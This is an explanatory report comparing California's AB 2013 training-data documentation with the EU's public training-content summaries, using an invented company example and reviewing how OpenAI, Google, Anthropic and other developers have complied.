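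AB 2013 has no provision on trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out. Developers are protected only by the general wording of "high-level summary", which applies equally to licensed archives, scraped websites and users' conversations. A developer that wants to keep one valuable source secret has no field for saying less about it, so it can only write in general terms and hope that the Attorney General accepts the result.

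### No list of individual works

Neither AB 2013 nor the Template requires a list of individual works. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on a particular drawing might learn from the California documentation where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, as Popular AI explains. The illustrator would still have to find out whether the dataset included the drawing. The EU Summary may help more if it names a dataset that anyone can download and search.

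Testing the model is not a reliable alternative because, as Shen and colleagues explain, a model can memorise a work without reproducing it, even when someone deliberately tries to extract it. They classify what both laws require as documentation, the level of transparency below any access to the data itself.

A separate California bill, AB 412, would go further by making developers identify and disclose the copyrighted works they trained on. Lawmakers were considering it again in June 2026. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that the necessary information often does not exist. Copyright does not require registration, so many web pages and pictures have no record of who owns them.

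### An invented example

Suppose Larkspur, an invented company, releases a text model in California and the EU. It trained the model on three public datasets, its own crawl of 2 million domains, and text licensed from newspapers.

| Source | Tokens | What the EU Summary must include |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset A | 5 trillion | Name and link |
| Public dataset B | 2.8 trillion | Name and link |
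| Public dataset C | 0.2 trillion | General description |
| Larkspur's crawl | 4 trillion | Details of the crawler, months of collection, kinds of content and 200,000 domains |
| Licensed newspapers | 0.5 trillion | Yes, and the modality (text) |

The public datasets total 8 trillion tokens, so the 3% threshold is 0.24 trillion. Datasets A and B are above it and C is below. The newspapers supplied about twice that much text, but Larkspur does not have to name them because the 3% rule does not apply to licensed data. If Larkspur were a small company, it would list only 1,000 of its 2 million domains, because 5% would be 100,000 and the lower limit applies. All the text totals 12.5 trillion tokens, so Larkspur ticks the highest band.

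Its California documentation could read:

> Larkspur trained its model on public text datasets, web pages collected by its own crawler, and licensed newspaper articles. It tested the model on public sets of exam questions. The datasets contain between 10 and 15 trillion tokens of unlabelled text, including articles, books, forum posts and source code. They help the model answer questions, write and program. They include personal information and material protected by copyright and trademark, but no aggregate consumer information. Larkspur licensed the newspaper articles and did not purchase any datasets. It removed duplicates, spam and illegal material to make the model more accurate and safer. The data was collected between January 2019 and March 2026, and collection continues. Larkspur first used the public datasets in May 2025, and the web pages, newspaper articles and exam questions in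 November 2025. It did not use synthetic data.

This covers all twelve topics in fewer than 150 words. If the Attorney General or a court read "sources or owners" strictly, Larkspur would have to add the names of the public datasets and the newspapers. On the looser reading, neither document names the newspapers. The owner of a large forum that Larkspur scraped could find the forum's domain in the EU Summary, but would learn from the California text only that Larkspur had used forum posts.

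## What must a developer covered by both laws do, and what have developers published?

Larkspur, the invented company, has to publish two documents, but it can write both from one internal record of its datasets. Some facts are hard to recover later, so it should start the record when it starts collecting data. For example, if it didn't count how much text it took from each domain, it may have to process the whole crawl again to find the top 10%.

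| | For both documents | Only for California | Only for the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | How the developer obtained the data | Sources or owners of licensed data | Links to large public datasets, crawler names, amount taken from each domain, models behind synthetic data |
| Size | Amount of data in each modality | Estimates for datasets that keep changing | Each public dataset's share of its modality |
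| Dates | Latest collection | Start of collection for all data, first use in development | Start of collection for scraped data, date the model enters the EU market |
| Content | Types of content | Intellectual property, personal information, aggregate consumer information | Languages |
| Handling | None | Cleaning and the reason for it, purpose of the data, test data | Measures on opt-outs and illegal content |

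The record also has to link each dataset to models and each model to products, because the EU Summary covers a model and the California documentation covers a product. If Larkspur fine-tuned its model on tax rulings and sold the result as a tax adviser, it would need California documentation before the launch. In the EU, it could usually wait for the next six-monthly update to its summary, unless the rulings materially changed the summary's content.

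A document written for one law does not satisfy the other. The California document does not follow the EU's Template, and a completed Template lacks several topics that California requires, such as the dates the datasets were first used. But California accepts any format, and the Template has optional comment fields. Larkspur could put the missing answers in those fields and post the result on its website, which would bring it close to having a single document for both laws.

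### Does the stricter law decide what the public learns?

Both documents are public, so anyone anywhere can read both. For each item, the public therefore seems to get whatever the stricter law requires. It would learn the names of large datasets from the EU Summary and the dates datasets were first used from the California documentation.

Developers have a strong reason not to answer both sets of questions fully. Shen and colleagues argue that complying with AB 2013 can increase the risk of a lawsuit, so a developer may rationally prefer the penalty for saying too little to liability under copyright or privacy law. A violation of AB 2013 may cost $2,500, while US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each registered work that a company wilfully infringed. The EU's maximum fines are high enough to change that preference if companies expect the AI Office to impose them.

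Developers can also reduce their risk by disclosing, in general terms, everything their data might contain. Shen and colleagues compare this with food labels. After US law required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. Similarly, a developer that writes that its data "may include" personal information is protected whether or not the datasets contain any.

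### What developers published in California

In January 2026 Goodwin called the first documents from OpenAI and Anthropic "early guideposts" and expected many other developers to base theirs on them. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* set a low standard, covering all the company's generative AI systems in five short paragraphs.

OpenAI gives direct but general answers on eight of the twelve topics. Its sources are public data, data from partners, information from users and trainers, and synthetic data. The datasets contain "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and audiovisual material. They help OpenAI's systems understand language and the world, and OpenAI processes them to improve performance and accuracy. It has been collecting data since about 2018 and first used the datasets in 2021.

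OpenAI says only that some training data "may" involve intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information. It doesn't say whether it bought or licensed any datasets, although AB 2013 requires an answer. It also names no models, so readers can't tell whether anything changed when OpenAI released a new one.

Google's statement is similarly brief and covers services from Ads and Search to YouTube and Gemini, according to Shen and colleagues. Google says more firmly than OpenAI that some datasets include personal information, aggregate consumer information or both. It says that datasets "may" include intellectual property, and that it relies on licences or on the law.

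Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's document the most detailed of the three. Anthropic tried to address all the topics and gave some information on how it acquired and processed data. *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, an article in the newsletter Model Republic, points out that the PDF's title still began with "[DRAFT]" and that the detection program Pangram classified the whole text as AI-generated. The title suggests that nobody checked the file carefully before posting it, though neither finding shows that the answers are wrong.

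xAI also describes its sources in broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material, as Popular AI reports.

Not every smaller developer has copied OpenAI's format. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) uses numbered headings that follow the law, so readers can easily see whether the company has addressed a topic. The answers under those headings can still be uninformative. Under the heading on purpose, Inflection AI writes that its datasets further its "public benefit mission" of uniting emotional intelligence with raw intelligence, which it could write about any dataset.

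### EU Summaries before enforcement

The large developers were slow to use the Template. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Both published a short description of the training data in the model card, a document about the model's design and performance. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, these descriptions did "not remotely resemble" what the Template requires.

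In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched the web, model repositories, technical reports and companies' legal pages for EU Summaries. They found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled the Template but did not use its title. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

They marked each of their 242 checks as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and gave the more important ones greater weight. The transparency score covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score covers whether people can access and understand the document.

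| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.90% | 97.14% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.02% | 71.11% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 86.97% | 94.74% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.50% | 86.01% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.30% | 24.54% |

Microsoft scored low because it left out the section on user data and did not say whether it had trained Phi-4 on public data. It answered that question by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

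The scores measure how well a developer filled in the form. Blankvoort and colleagues read documents and could not inspect the datasets, so a well-written false answer could score highly. They also chose the scoring weights themselves and had not yet tested them with rightsholders or regulators.

A developer with simple data sources also has an easier task. Most of the checks on scraped data apparently did not apply to Apertus or SmolLM3, and Bria AI used only licensed data. Bielik had to describe scraped data, and that section scored only 51% for usefulness. So although the high scores show that the Template is workable for small organisations, they don't prove that a company with a huge crawl could do as well.

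### EU Summaries since enforcement

Many more summaries appeared around 2 August 2026, when enforcement began. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, is dated 2 July, more than seven months after Gemini 3 launched. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, although GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025. OpenAI completed its summary for GPT-6 Astra on time, on 2 September, the day before the model entered the EU market.

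Two of the researchers behind the January study work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which has kept searching for published summaries. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports the count as of 7 August. By early December, according to the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, it had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them from A+ to F. It also listed 46 models that, in its preliminary view, needed a summary and had none.

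| Provider | Summaries found | Transparency | Usefulness | Models apparently without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Microsoft | 20 | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| OpenAI | 7 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |

The number of missing summaries partly depends on what counts as a separate model. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be allowed if Sol were only a variant of Luna. Google treats the Gemini 3 Pro family as one model, and the lab objects that this hides differences in how Google trained the models in that family. Anthropic and Mistral have published separate summaries for related models.

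Enforcement seems to have encouraged publication. In August the lab found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, and by December it had also found some from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. Between those months, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said some of them had not published the training data form, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

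The content has improved much less. The highest grades still go to small or public-interest developers such as Pleias, a French company with an A+ on both measures. In August the lab reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the Template requires a list of domains. The lab found no information in Anthropic's summary about which domains it had scraped, although Reddit sued the company in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. Mistral had not named its crawler, and xAI had not described any relevant measures in its section on removing illegal content.

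Some of these omissions may be due to uncertainty. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported that developers were unsure about the scope of the top 10% rule. That could explain a list that is too short, but it is unlikely to explain one with no domains.

### OpenAI's two documents compared

OpenAI's documents provide a direct test of whether the stricter law determines what the public learns. The right-hand column comes from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

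| | California documentation | EU Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All generative AI systems | One model |
| Size | "Trillions of tokens" | Highest band for text, images, audio and video |
| Public datasets | None named | Common Crawl |
| Crawler | Not mentioned | GPTBot, which OpenAI designed to respect robots.txt |
| Websites | Not mentioned | Categories, such as patent repositories and government resources |
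| User data | Information from users | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to settings and opt-outs |
| Synthetic data | Yes | From GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models |
| Collection | About 2018 onwards | Crawled data from about March 2013 to May 2026; some other data as late as August 2026 |
| First use | 2021 | No field |
| Personal information | May be included | Filters reduce it |
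| Aggregate consumer information | May be included | No field |

OpenAI's EU Summary is clearly more informative than its California text, and most of what it adds is information that California does not require. But in several fields where the EU's requirements are strict, OpenAI's answers are no better than its California text.

OpenAI ticked text, images, audio and video as types of public data it had used, but named only one large dataset, Common Crawl, for text. If no image dataset passed the Template's 3% threshold, OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them, because 33 datasets of 3% each add up to only 99%. The same goes for audio and video. OpenAI may have used that many, but it seems at least as likely that its list is incomplete.

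OpenAI ticked "Other" rather than yes or no on the question about licences, and wrote that it has "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives. A newspaper's readers would learn no more from this answer than from the California text.

In its California disclosure, OpenAI said that it started collecting data in about 2018, but it gave 2013 as the start of the crawled data for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so someone else may have collected the oldest pages, or the date may refer to when the pages first appeared. OpenAI names only its own crawler and doesn't explain the discrepancy. A lawyer would quickly find this inconsistency, which gives developers another reason to keep both documents vague.

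The size bands also provide little information. Open Future, a European think tank, had proposed that providers disclose the exact size and composition of their data, and complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office settled for broad ranges. GPT-6 Astra's training data is in the top band, which has no upper limit, for all four modalities.

### Can people find out whether a developer used their work?

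Even a perfect EU Summary would only describe the data. Reading that a model trained on "images from publicly available sources" tells an illustrator almost nothing about whether a particular drawing was used. Shen and colleagues therefore want creators to be able to query the data, which they call "membership access".

Such a service would be hard to build well. An exact search for a passage would miss a translation or paraphrase, while a looser search would report common phrases the author did not originate. The answer also wouldn't show what the model can reproduce. Shen and colleagues cite research in which language models completed passages word for word without having trained on them, apparently by joining fragments of other texts. An outsider could verify a "no" only by inspecting the data.

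Authors who sue can sometimes inspect training data for unauthorised use of their works, as a US federal court allowed in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*. This gives them far more information than either transparency law does, but they must first pay to bring a case.

AB 412, the California bill on copyrighted works, would let copyright owners get an answer from developers without a lawsuit, and sue if they received no answer. Under the bill as introduced, owners could claim $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever was greater, plus legal fees (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 412*, 2025). OpenAI opposes a duty to answer. Its copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, told state lawmakers in December 2025 that AI companies were already collaborating more with copyright holders, and cited OpenAI's contract with the Associated Press (Wu, *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*,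 2025). Such contracts help large publishers, but an individual illustrator is unlikely to be offered one.

The European Commission recommends that providers answer rightsholders' questions about unlisted domains. This compromise should take little extra effort, because providers already need to count the content from each domain to identify the top 10%. For an artist with a personal website, the reply could be nearly as useful as a search for the work itself.

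The recommended service would be less useful to a novelist whose books circulate on pirate sites, because the novelist would have to guess which domains to ask about. The recommendation also covers only the provider's own scraping, so a provider could truthfully answer "no" even if it had obtained a copy through Common Crawl. OpenAI does not offer such a service in its summary for GPT-6 Astra.

Partial disclosure has practical uses. A website owner who learns the name GPTBot can look for it in the server logs and block it, which is why the AI Accountability Lab criticised Mistral for not naming its crawler. ChatGPT users who read that OpenAI may train on their conversations can change their settings. Common Crawl has a public index, so anyone can check whether a snapshot contains their site, but the lab found that most providers name Common Crawl without saying which snapshots they used.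 Adding the snapshot dates would take one line and make the check much more useful.

Rivals can also use these disclosures to find training data, as xAI argues in its lawsuit. This objection is strongest for unusual sources and very weak for Common Crawl, which AI developers already know about.

Will Orr thinks the larger problem is that neither law makes developers reveal how they decide what data to keep. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that disclosure won't produce accountability while the practices, standards and rationales behind AI systems stay hidden. For example, OpenAI's EU Summary repeatedly describes the training data as filtered for "quality", but doesn't explain what OpenAI counts as quality or what it threw away.
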